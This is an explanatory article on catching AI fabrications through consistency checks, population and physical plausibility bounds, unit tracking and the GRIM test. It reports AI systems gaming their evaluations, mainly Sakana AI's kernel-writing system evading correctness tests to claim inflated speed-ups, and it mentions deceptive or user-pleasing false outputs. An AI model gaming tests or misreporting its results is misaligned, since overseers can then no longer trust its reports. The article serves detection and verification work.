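# Catching AI Fabrications with Consistency and Plausibility Checks

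## What a consistency check can and cannot prove

A consistency check tests whether several statements can all be true together. Graders of language models usually compare answers with the ground truth, or correct answer. A consistency check doesn't need the correct answer, which is useful because people mostly ask a model questions whose answers they don't know. In an invented example, someone asks a model about a clinic, and it replies, "The clinic treated 1,200 patients in 2024. Children made up 35% of them, and the clinic treated 900 adults."

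Thirty-five per cent of 1,200 patients is 420 children, which leaves 780 adults, not 900. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since a true share between 34.5% and 35.5% leaves between 774 and 786 adults. The three figures cannot all be true, and a reader can establish this without seeing the clinic's records. But the arithmetic doesn't show which figure is wrong. Changing the total to about 1,385 patients, the share of children to 25%, or the number of adults to 780 would each remove the contradiction.

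### Fabrications and how they arise

Here, a fabrication is a statement, figure, source or result that a model presents as fact without a basis for it, whatever the cause. A hallucination is a fabrication that a model makes by mistake. A deceptive output is a false or misleading statement that a model makes despite holding information to the contrary. Papers define these terms differently. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts as deception any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, which includes hallucinated citations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses a narrower notion of lying, which requires that the speaker believe the statement is false and intend the listener to accept it.

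A false statement usually doesn't reveal why the model made it. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and produce a plausible completion, it may have mixed evidence but have been trained to agree with the user, or it may be pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The statement is the same in all three cases. A contradiction between figures is therefore evidence of an error but very weak evidence about motive, and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats a contradiction by itself as insufficient evidence of deception in its grading rules.

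*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plain mistakes, which need no motive, to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a very large body of writing. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows none, and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. The paper proves that even error-free training text leads to errors on such facts. The error rate is roughly at least the share of these facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

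Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. The model therefore states a specific figure in a well-formed sentence. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A person has only one birthday, so anyone could see that at least two of those dates were wrong. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

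### The general form of a check

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the idea a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which nobody need know. A consistency rule has two parts, a relation P between the questions and a relation Q between the answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

In the clinic example, the three questions are how many patients the clinic has (y₁), what share of them are children (y₂) and how many are adults (y₃). P is the condition that all three questions concern the same clinic and year, and that the clinic counts each patient once, as a child or as an adult. Q is then the equation y₃ = y₁ × (1 − y₂). The checker substitutes the model's answers for the unknown y's and checks whether Q still holds.

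If the model's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the true answers, the y's, do satisfy it. The rule can also be an inequality. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They devised the framework for tasks where people cannot grade the answers, and tried it on chess positions and forecasts, among other things.

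Correcting every wrong answer would make the set consistent, so the number of wrong answers is at least the smallest number of changes that would restore consistency. That minimum is one in the clinic example and two in the birthday example.

To guess where an error lies, statistical offices look for the smallest set of fields they can change to make a record satisfy all the rules. Fellegi and Holt published this principle in 1976, and *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) builds on it. More trusted fields can be given a higher weight. Changing any one of the clinic's three figures would make them consistent, so the principle doesn't single one out. Suppose the reply had also stated that the clinic treated 300 children. Then 900 and 300 add up to 1,200, and the 35% is the only figure that could be changed on its own to make the set consistent. That makes the 35% the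 best guess, but the guess could still be wrong, because a model that invented the total and derived two counts from it would produce three figures that agree and are all false.

Passing a consistency check doesn't prove that a claim is true, because invented figures can agree with each other. For example, the arithmetic in "1,200 patients, 35% children, 780 adults" is correct even if every number is made up. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes in its review of detection methods that many factual hallucinations produce no internal contradiction.

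### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers had the idea first. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path through a large network. If the network has no one-way links, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions and know there is a fault if the distances differ. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives an even simpler example, that a number and its negative must have the same square. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing. They extend it from questions whose answers are hard to obtain to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge.

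Researchers can measure how many errors such relations miss when the correct answers are known. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. A typical relation was that a paraphrased input should get the same answer. The inputs came from labeled datasets, so the researchers could also check whether the model's answer to the original input was right.

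| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The first answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relation was violated in only a little over a quarter of those. First answers were right about 63% of the time overall and about 66% of the time when the relation held, so a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Cho and colleagues suggest that a wrong first answer often leads to a similarly wrong second one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each test applied a single relation. Applying several relations to the same answer would presumably catch more errors.

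### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that every true set of answers must satisfy, while a soft constraint is one that true answers usually satisfy. In an article on the automatic editing of official statistics, Scholtus illustrates the difference with a company's accounts. Profit equals turnover minus costs by definition, so a record that breaks this rule certainly contains an error. Profit above 60% of turnover is suspicious, but companies occasionally earn that much. Software that treats the 60% rule as hard will mark some correct records as wrong, but without the rule it will miss errors that a human editor would have queried.

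Fluri and colleagues mainly use hard constraints, accepting that they will find fewer faults so that every fault they find is real. It is easy to mistake a weaker rule for a hard one, because a rule is hard only if its premise is true. For example, the rule that a paraphrase must get the same answer holds only if the paraphrase preserves the meaning, which automatic paraphrases sometimes fail to do. According to Terragni, Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the software behind those tests, gives false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Even the clinic's equation assumes that no patient is counted twice. A patient who turned 18 during the year might appear in both counts, although it would take 120 such patients to explain the gap.

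### Within an answer, across answers, against the world

The clinic check uses only one answer. It takes very little effort and works even when the text's author, human or machine, is no longer available for questions. It cannot detect any fabrication whose parts are consistent with each other.

Checks across answers need access to the model. The checker can resample, which means asking the same question several times and comparing the replies, or ask different questions whose answers must agree. Resampling exposes guesses that vary, like the three birthdays, but misses errors that the model repeats every time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore aim their method only at arbitrary and incorrect hallucinations, which they call confabulations.

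Checks against outside knowledge use something the model did not supply, such as a source document or a plausibility bound. A plausibility bound is an upper or lower limit on a quantity, based on a population, a physical law or a known total. If the clinic's town has 800 residents and the clinic serves nobody else, it cannot have 1,200 patients, however well the other figures agree.

A figure that fits the rest of the text and matches an outside reference may still not come from where its author says it did. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, points out that neither kind of agreement tests whether a number came from the computer run that supposedly produced it. Consistency checks also miss true statements chosen or framed to mislead, because these contain no false figure.

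### Measuring a detector

Many methods give each answer a suspicion score instead of a verdict. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random fabrication as more suspicious than a random correct answer, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a detector scores three fabrications at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four correct answers at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a fabrication with a correct answer. The 0.9 is higher than all four correct answers' scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.3 is higher than two, so the fabrication has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

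Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are fabrications. If the checker flags everything scoring above 0.5, it flags two fabrications and one correct answer, so precision is 2/3. Suppose the model improves and gives ten correct answers for each one in the example, all with the same score as the original. The AUROC is still 0.75, but the checker now flags two fabrications and ten correct answers, and precision drops to 2/12, or 17%. A user therefore cannot work out from a published AUROC how many warnings will be false.

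The fabrication rate changed in that example. This rate is the share of a model's outputs on one kind of task that are fabrications, and it depends heavily on both the model and the task. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 hallucinated on 17% of questions in one set and 28% in another. On the second set, the older GPT-3.5 reached 55%. For invented citations, Shi and colleagues quote rates from 6% to over 90%.

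The base rate is how often the thing claimed occurs in the relevant population. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, a town of 20,000 should have about two patients, so a model's report of 300 is suspect. The fabrication rate is how often the model makes up figures of this kind. If 30 of its last 200 were fabrications, the rate is 15%. Before reading a claim, a checker should use the fabrication rate as the probability that it is fabricated. The base rate then helps the checker judge whether that particular claim is believable. If a check raises a warning, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines that warning with the starting probability.

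### The order of work

*Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) ranks rules by how many kinds of information they require, from the range of a single value up to comparisons across several variables, times and sources, and notes that data editors commonly work in the same order. For a model's answer, the checker would begin with units, ranges and arithmetic, which need only the text. The checker would then apply plausibility bounds from populations and totals they already trust. Resampling and related questions would follow, since they require further calls to the model, two or three per input in *LLMORPH*. Reading the cited source, rerunning the analysis and asking an expert would come last.

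Some of the later steps have become cheap. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) puts the cost of automatically comparing a citation with its source at a little over one US cent, or $110 to $122 for 10,000 citations. An expert's hour costs far more, and *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends a cascade that uses fast screens to select cases for expensive review. A claim that the evidence neither supports nor undermines stays "unknown" and never counts as supported. A figure that has passed only the fast screens should also be labeled "unknown".

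If tests are independent and one failure is enough to reject an answer, running them in increasing order of cost divided by chance of failure gives the lowest average cost. Ünlüyurt (2025) reviews this result in *Sequential testing problem*. The cheapest test therefore does not always go first. Suppose a units check costs 1 cent and 1 in 100 answers fails it, while resampling costs 10 cents and 1 in 4 answers fails it. The ratios are 100 and 40, so resampling should go first, which gives an average cost of 10.75 cents per answer instead of 10.90. With soft constraints, one failure is not enough to reject an answer, so the formula does not apply without changes.

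## Bounding a number with populations, base rates and physical limits

A checker who knows roughly how many people live in a country, and how many die there each year, can reject many invented figures without looking anything up. The Fallacy Files (2022), a website about errors in reasoning, calls this credibility checking and places it halfway between questioning a claim and fully fact-checking it. The checker needs a few trusted benchmarks. Math Blog's *Stat-Spotting*, a review of a book by the sociologist Joel Best, lists some for the United States: about 300 million people and, each year, 4 million births, 2.5 million deaths and 18,000 homicides. These figures date from the 2000s, and the population has grown since, but a benchmark that is off by 20% is still accurate enough to catch a tenfold error.

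### The procedure

1. State the claim as a quantity with a unit, a place and a period.
2. Find a population that the quantity must fit inside.
3. Narrow that population to the relevant subgroup.
4. Estimate the quantity independently, by multiplying factors that are already known.
5. Compare the claim with the estimate by order of magnitude.

Step 1 often means turning a rate into a total. A sociologist writing for The Society Pages discusses the claim that 24 people per minute in the United States are victims of rape, physical violence or stalking by a partner. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the claim amounts to 12.6 million people a year, or about 4% of the population at the time. The sociologist had started drilling undergraduates on the size of the US population because many didn't know it and couldn't tell whether such a number was large.

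The population in step 2 is an upper limit only if the count includes each person at most once. A country's deaths cannot outnumber its people, because each person dies only once, but its medical appointments can, because one person can have several.

A narrower population gives a lower upper bound. According to Math Blog, one claim from the 1980s put abductions and murders of children by strangers at 50,000 a year. That is a tiny share of the whole population, but if all of those children had been murdered, their number would have been nearly three times Best's benchmark for homicide victims of all ages.

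For step 4, suppose a checker needs the number of Americans aged 12 to 17. Multiplying four million births a year by the six years in that age range gives 24 million. The estimate is independent only if none of its factors comes from the model that made the claim.

The rougher an estimate is, the further a claim should be from it before raising a warning. If a checker multiplies three numbers and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error would be nearer a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. A claim that is twice such an estimate is no cause for concern. If it is 20 times the estimate, the gap is too large to be explained by the estimate's roughness, although a mistaken unit conversion might explain it.

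### Child gun deaths that doubled every year

*Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (Best, 2001) describes a dissertation prospectus that opened with the statistic "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." Best assumed that the student had miscopied it, but the 1995 journal article the student cited contained the same sentence.

The claim gives no starting figure, so Best assumes that one child was shot dead in 1950. The number in a later year t is then 2^(t − 1950).

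| Year | Implied deaths | Best's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1,024 | |
| 1965 | 32,768 | The FBI identified 9,960 homicides, adults included |
| 1970 | 1 million | |
| 1980 | 1.1 billion | More than four times the US population |
| 1983 | 8.6 billion | Nearly twice the world's population |
| 1987 | 137 billion | About 110 billion people had ever lived |
| 1995 | 35 trillion | |

The 1965 row is strong evidence but not quite proof, because "gunned down" might include suicides and accidents, which the FBI's count of homicides leaves out. The 1980 row is proof, and the claim was already impossible by 1978, because the figure for that year, a quarter of the one for 1980, is larger than the whole US population. Assuming a single death in 1950 favors the claim as much as possible, since any larger starting number would make the figures exceed the population sooner.

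Best traced the sentence to a yearbook from the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, which stated in 1994 that the annual number of children killed by guns "has doubled since 1950". The article's author changed the meaning by rewording it. Doubling once in 44 years is growth of 1.6% a year, while the reworded version implies 100%. A language model that paraphrases its sources could make the same mistake.

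The yearbook's own claim easily passes the population test. Best points out, however, that the US population grew by about 73% over the period. If deaths doubled, deaths per resident rose by only about 16% (2 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 1.16). Best also asks who counted as a child, since some of the Fund's statistics on violence included everyone under 25, and whether the deaths included suicides and accidents. These are questions of definition, and they can't be settled by comparing the number with a ceiling.

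### An invented claim about homicides

Suppose a model generates the claim that homicide killed 250,000 people in the United States in 2007. The claim has a unit, a place and a period. The victims must be among everyone who died in the country that year, about 2.5 million people by Best's benchmark.

A checker who doubts the benchmark can test it too. If 300 million people each live about 78 years, and the population's size and age structure stay constant, about 3.8 million die each year. The true number should be lower because the US population was growing, and so was younger than a constant one. The estimate and the benchmark are within a factor of two, which is close enough here.

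The claimed figure of 250,000 homicides is below the ceiling, but it would be 10% of all deaths. Homicides usually account for 18,000 of 2.5 million deaths, or 0.7%, so the claim is about 14 times too high for an ordinary year. The checker can also make an estimate without national crime figures. Suppose their city of 500,000 people had 40 murders in 2007. The country has 600 times as many people, which suggests 24,000 murders. One city is a poor sample, but if the model's figure were right, a typical city of that size would have had more than 400 murders.

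The ceiling alone would have ruled out an answer of 3 million, but an answer of 21,000 would have passed both the ceiling and the usual-share checks despite being off by thousands.

### Hard ceilings and soft base rates

A population total sets a hard upper limit on a claimed number when it is certain that the total is correct and that both figures cover the same place and period and use the same definitions. A total rounded to 2.5 million can rule out a claim of 3 million deaths but not one of 2.52 million, because the exact total may be slightly above 2.5 million.

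A base rate is only a soft constraint, because true figures can depart from it. COVID-19 had no recorded deaths in the United States in 2019, so a checker relying on that year's causes of death would have rejected the true figure for 2020. Surprising but true results in mathematics would fail a similar test. False claims can also pass, because the test measures only how ordinary a claim is. This matters more with a language model than with a careless typist, who might add three zeros by accident. A model imitates human writing, so its invented figures will presumably tend to be of ordinary size, where base rates are least useful.

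A base rate also misleads if it comes from the wrong reference class, the group the checker compares the case to. In the earlier example, 300 cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 looked suspect in a town of 20,000. But if the figure counts patients at the town's hospital, and the hospital is a specialist center serving a region of three million, then the right population is the region's, and the base rate predicts exactly 300 cases.

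The wrong reference class can also make a large figure look small. Skeptoid's *use caution when reading anything about guns* (2014) discusses a commentator who divided the number of firearm homicides among 12- to 17-year-olds in 2010, 708, by the entire US population. The result, 0.000226%, seemed too small to worry about. The right denominator is the number of people aged 12 to 17, roughly 24 million by the estimate above. Dividing by that gives about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, which is 13 times as high. An arithmetic check would not have caught the error, because the count and the division were both correct.

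### A physical limit: Sakana AI's speed-ups

Physical limits can replace populations when the claim is about a machine. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and refine kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). The company measured each kernel's speed-up, the running time of the existing code divided by that of the new code. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported that on 186 of 250 tasks the new code was at least as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library, with a median speed-up of 1.52. For a few operations they reported speed-ups of 50 or more. The company's headline claim was larger. It said that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance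 Gains*.

Outsiders tested the published kernels and could not confirm the gains. On 22 February, two days after the paper's date, the company thanked readers for finding that the system had "cheated", in a statement that Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. It conceded that the system had evaded the test of its code's correctness in a number of cases, apologized, and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report.

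The company's researchers published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025). They ran a newer system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. The system and the set of tasks had changed, so the 1.49 doesn't directly confirm the original median of 1.52, but that median held up much better than the first paper's very high figures.

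The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark whose developers later published a way to rule out impossible results. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip.

- **Arithmetic:** The job takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion of them per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
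- **Memory:** The chip must read two matrices and write a third, at two bytes per number, which comes to about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The chip can do both at once, so the minimum time is the larger of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. If the reported time for a kernel is shorter, something is wrong. The minimum also limits the speed-up. If the existing code takes 0.2 milliseconds, a replacement can be at most 0.2 / 0.138, or about 1.45, times as fast, so a claimed speed-up of 50 is impossible.

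A speed-up of 50 is possible for some tasks, however. One of the company's largest claims, a speed-up of about 57, was for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which contains only zeros away from its diagonal. If each matrix has n rows and columns, code that treats the diagonal matrix like any other performs about n³ multiplications, while code that skips the zeros needs only n². A legitimate replacement could therefore be far more than 57 times as fast if the original code was inefficient enough, and the follow-up paper lists inefficient original code among the benchmark's flaws. A large speed-up is a reason for suspicion, but the decisive test is whether the running time is below the minimum the chip allows.

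Even that limit depends on assumptions about the number format and the algorithm. The figure of 990 trillion operations applies to numbers stored in a particular 16-bit format, and a kernel that used a less precise format could run faster. Some algorithms also multiply large matrices with fewer operations than the standard method. A kernel that has to use the standard method and the 16-bit format cannot beat the limit. Even coming very near it is suspicious, because the limit assumes that the chip never idles, so the Stanford developers advise a closer look at any kernel that does.

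Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, turned this kind of limit into an automatic check at Nvidia. They also gave a language model a description of the required work and had it review the code. They found that without such filtering, cheating would have inflated reported speed-ups by a factor of up to 1.9. That would turn a real speed-up of 1.5 into 2.85, which is still believable. The reviewer is needed as well because kernels that cheat can easily stay within the physical limit.

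Absurd figures still turn up. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early runs with AI agents sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000x. The researchers judged these implausible and added rules against cheating to every agent's instructions.

To judge more modest claims, a checker needs a base rate, which depends heavily on the reference class. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that, under stricter tests, kernels written by language models had an average speed-up below 1, meaning they were slower than PyTorch. But Hari and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's average speed-up depended on its tools. It was 0.40 when the model wrote low-level code directly, and 1.56 when it used a simpler programming language and estimates of how much faster each kernel could run. So a claimed speed-up of 1.5 would be surprising for the first setup but normal for the second.

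### How well language models judge numerical claims

Checking figures by hand is slow, and using another language model could save time. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, proposed that a numerate model should rank "John's height is 1.75 metres" above "John's height is 999.999 metres". Recent studies instead give a model a claim with written evidence and ask whether the claim is true. This tests whether the model can compare numbers in two texts, but not whether it would find a figure implausible without help.

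For *NumPert* (November 2025), Aarnes and Setty took 260 true and 604 false numerical claims from fact-checking sites and altered the numbers in six ways. Some changes left a true claim true, such as writing "twelve" for "12". Others made it false, so a robust model should have changed its verdict. For *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), they repeated the test with newer models and trained small open models from the Qwen3 family on altered claims. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on true claims before and after changes that made them false.

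| Change to a true claim | GPT-5 (2025 study) | GPT-5.4 Pro (2026 study) | Qwen3-8B trained on altered claims (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so still true | 76 | 78 | 93 |
| Different value, with "about" | 94 | 93 | 96 |
| Different value, written in words | 86 | 86 | 96 |
| Range that excludes the true value | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| Random number of the same length | 89 | 90 | 99.5 |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | 33 | 39 | 98 |
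| Digits hidden behind # signs | 20 | 17 | 100 |

Across the six changes, GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% and the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 97.7%. The gap makes the larger model look worse at comparing numbers than it is, because most of the gap comes from the last two rows. On the other four changes, GPT-5.4 Pro scored between 86% and 93%. When Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of two other models in the 2025 study, they found that the models often treated the minus sign as a typo and filled in hidden digits from the evidence. A human reader might well do the same, and it is debatable whether a claim with a hidden number is false.

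The first row shows a different weakness. GPT-5.4 Pro called about a fifth of the unaltered true claims false, even when given the evidence. A model that tends to answer "false" will do well on altered claims but raise many false alarms on true ones. Showing a model examples of altered claims can make this worse. In the 2025 study, such examples raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, from 59% to 88% on claims with added minus signs, but lowered it from 72% to 63% on unaltered true claims.

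Training on ordinary claims alone made Qwen3-8B much worse at detecting altered numbers. It reached 96% on unaltered true claims but only 9% on altered ones, apparently because it had learned to recognize claims that looked like the evidence without comparing the numbers. Training on altered claims fixed this, and it helped most with small errors. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points when the altered number was within 10% of the original, and by 2.9 points when it was more than 100% away. Such a model is therefore a useful complement to a plausibility bound, which catches only large errors, but it needs the right evidence, which Aarnes and Setty supplied in every test.

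Training made Qwen3-8B worse at a further test, in which the claim stayed the same and a number in the evidence changed. The trained model gave the right verdict 78% of the time, against 91% for the untrained version. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, but the claim required it to check which was larger, and plausibility bounds depend on that comparison. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to about 98% on both tests. Without such training, it is safer to have the model extract the claimed figure and the limit, and let ordinary software compare them.

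## Checking units, totals and summary statistics

Some wrong figures conflict with the units or the other numbers in the same answer, so a checker can find them without a plausibility bound.

### Following the units

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave language models a problem about a carpenter who cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and asked for the total length in meters. Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model, multiplied 11 by 330, got 3,630 centimeters, and then gave "3630 meters" as its final answer. Dimensional analysis finds the mistake by carrying the units through the calculation and canceling them like numbers:

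11 boards × 330 cm/board × 1 m/100 cm = 36.3 m

The boards cancel, then the centimeters, which leaves meters. The model skipped the last factor and changed the label from centimeters to meters, so its answer is 100 times too large. A plausibility bound would also have caught the error, because the answer implies that each board is as long as the Eiffel Tower is tall.

Addition, subtraction and comparison make sense only between quantities with the same dimension and the same unit. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, mass or money. Multiplication and division work between any quantities, but the units multiply or divide too. The 3,630 meters would pass a test of dimensions alone, because centimeters and meters both measure length, so the checker has to track units as well.

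A wrong dimension often means that a step is missing. *VerityMath* (Toh, Puduppully and Chen, 2024) shows a program that a small model wrote to price two $30 shirts at a discount. The program multiplied 2 shirts by $30 per shirt to get $60. It then calculated the discount per shirt and subtracted it from the $60 total, which subtracts dollars per shirt from dollars. With a 40% discount, this gives $48 instead of the correct $36. Because $48 is a plausible total, only the units reveal the error. Unit checks also work outside physics, since shirts, patients or households can serve as units.

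Dimensional analysis can't detect a wrong number that has the right unit. If the program had used a 30% discount by mistake, every unit would still have matched.

### A missing zero

In October 2024, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder published *From e-waste to living space*, a study of flame retardants in household products made of black plastic. They estimated that contaminated kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one flame retardant, BDE-209. They compared this with the US reference dose, a benchmark for judging health effects, which is 7,000 ng a day per kilogram of body weight. For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, the dose is

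60 kg × 7,000 ng/kg per day = 420,000 ng per day

*From e-waste to living space* gave the reference dose as 42,000 instead of 420,000. The units were right, but the missing zero made the estimated exposure look like 83% of the reference dose when it was only 8%. In December 2024, the *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024) replaced the statement that the exposure "would approach" the reference dose with one that put it an order of magnitude lower. The case inspired The Black Spatula Project, which investigates whether language models can find errors in papers. According to the project, many people had thrown out their black plastic utensils.

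That multiplication could not reveal a second error in the same comparison. The researchers had misinterpreted the formula, from an earlier study, that they used to get the 34,700. Their second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2025) lowered the exposure to 7,900 ng a day, or about 2% of the reference dose. Finding this error meant going back to the earlier study and working out what its formula measured. Neither correction changed the paper's main conclusion, because the researchers had set out to learn whether the products contained flame retardants, not whether they were dangerous.

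### Totals, percentages and dates

Parts must add up to their total, but rounding can leave a small gap. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) checked 71 psychology articles for impossible numbers. It found minor problems in 21.1% of the articles, moderate ones in 7.0% and substantial ones in 22.5%. These percentages add up to 50.6%, but the reported total of 50.7% is correct. The counts were 15, 5 and 16, which makes 36 of 71, or 50.70%, and all three percentages were rounded down.

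A checker can work out the largest gap that rounding could cause. A figure rounded to the nearest unit u is at most u/2 from its exact value. If k rounded parts have a rounded total, the gap can therefore be at most

(k + 1) × u/2

For the three percentages above, u is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2 percentage points. When the total is exactly 100%, only the parts contribute rounding error, so five whole-number percentages can add up to anything from 98 to 102.

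The gap reaches this limit only if every figure rounds in the direction that widens it. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so a typical gap is about 0.29u × √(k + 1). For 12 monthly figures and their annual total, the limit is 6.5 units and a typical gap is about 1. A gap of 7 therefore proves that there is an error or a difference in definitions, and a gap of 5 is strong evidence of one, though rounding could still explain it.

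The same reasoning applies to accounting identities, equations that hold by definition. Suppose a model's summary of a company's accounts gives opening cash of $4.2 million, receipts of $9.7 million, payments of $8.1 million and closing cash of $6.1 million. Opening cash plus receipts minus payments is $5.8 million, $0.3 million less than the stated closing cash. If all four figures were rounded to the nearest $0.1 million, rounding can explain at most $0.2 million of that gap. Before calling this an error, the checker should ask whether the equation is missing a term, since a company that holds foreign currency may list the effect of exchange rates on a separate line.

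An overall percentage must lie between the percentages for the groups that make it up. If 62% of boys and 70% of girls passed an exam, the overall rate cannot be 72%. If the answer also mentions 800 boys and 200 girls, the overall rate must be about 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 70%, or 63.6%. A rise from 4% to 6% can be described as a rise of two percentage points or a rise of 50%, so a checker should try both readings before raising a warning.

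Dates can be checked in similar ways. Someone born in 1950 who died in 2010 was 59 or 60. A letter dated "Tuesday, July 4, 2026" has the wrong weekday, because that date falls on a Saturday. If a model picks a weekday at random to go with an invented date, this test will catch it six times out of seven. Genuine documents can also fail, because people sometimes write the wrong weekday and some countries changed calendars centuries later than others.

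### The GRIM test

Psychologists often ask people for a rating from 1 to 7 and publish the mean. The GRIM test, which stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means, asks whether whole-number ratings could produce that mean. Brown and Heathers introduce it with a spoof study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate their belief that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19. Every rating is a whole number, so their total must be one too. Since 28 × 5.19 is 145.32, the closest possible totals are 145 and 146:

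145 / 28 = 5.1786, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.2143, which rounds to 5.21

No total gives 5.19. Either the mean is wrong, or the number of students is, or some of the ratings were not whole numbers.

The mean of N whole numbers is a multiple of 1/N, so there are N possible means from one whole number up to the next. That range contains 100 two-decimal numbers. If N is below 100, the possible means are more than 0.01 apart, so no two round to the same two-decimal number. About N in 100 two-decimal means are therefore attainable, and a mean with random decimals passes the test about N% of the time. At N = 100, every two-decimal mean is attainable and the test can't detect anything.

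A paper with several wrong means is easier to catch than a paper with one, because all of them have to pass.

| People in the group | Chance that one random mean passes | Chance that six all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 75 | 75% | 18% |
| 90 | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The test also works when each person's score is the average of several questions. With N people, L questions and D decimals, a random mean fails with probability 1 − NL/10^D, or never if that is negative. Three questions for 28 people count as 84 answers, so the test is much weaker than for a single question. The test works for larger groups when results are percentages. A percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three, so groups can have up to 1,000 people. In an example from Brown and Heathers, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would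 be 29.2%.

If the exact mean ends in a 5 at the third decimal, some software rounds it up and some rounds it to the nearest even digit. Brown and Heathers accept either result. Their preprint wrongly gives the mean of 88 answers that total 297 as exactly 3.125. The correct mean is 3.375, and a total of 275 would give 3.125.

### What the impossible means turned out to be

To try the test, Brown and Heathers collected 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Most had no suitable data or had samples too large for the test, which left 71. Of these, 36 reported at least one mean that was inconsistent with the sample size, and 16 of those reported several.

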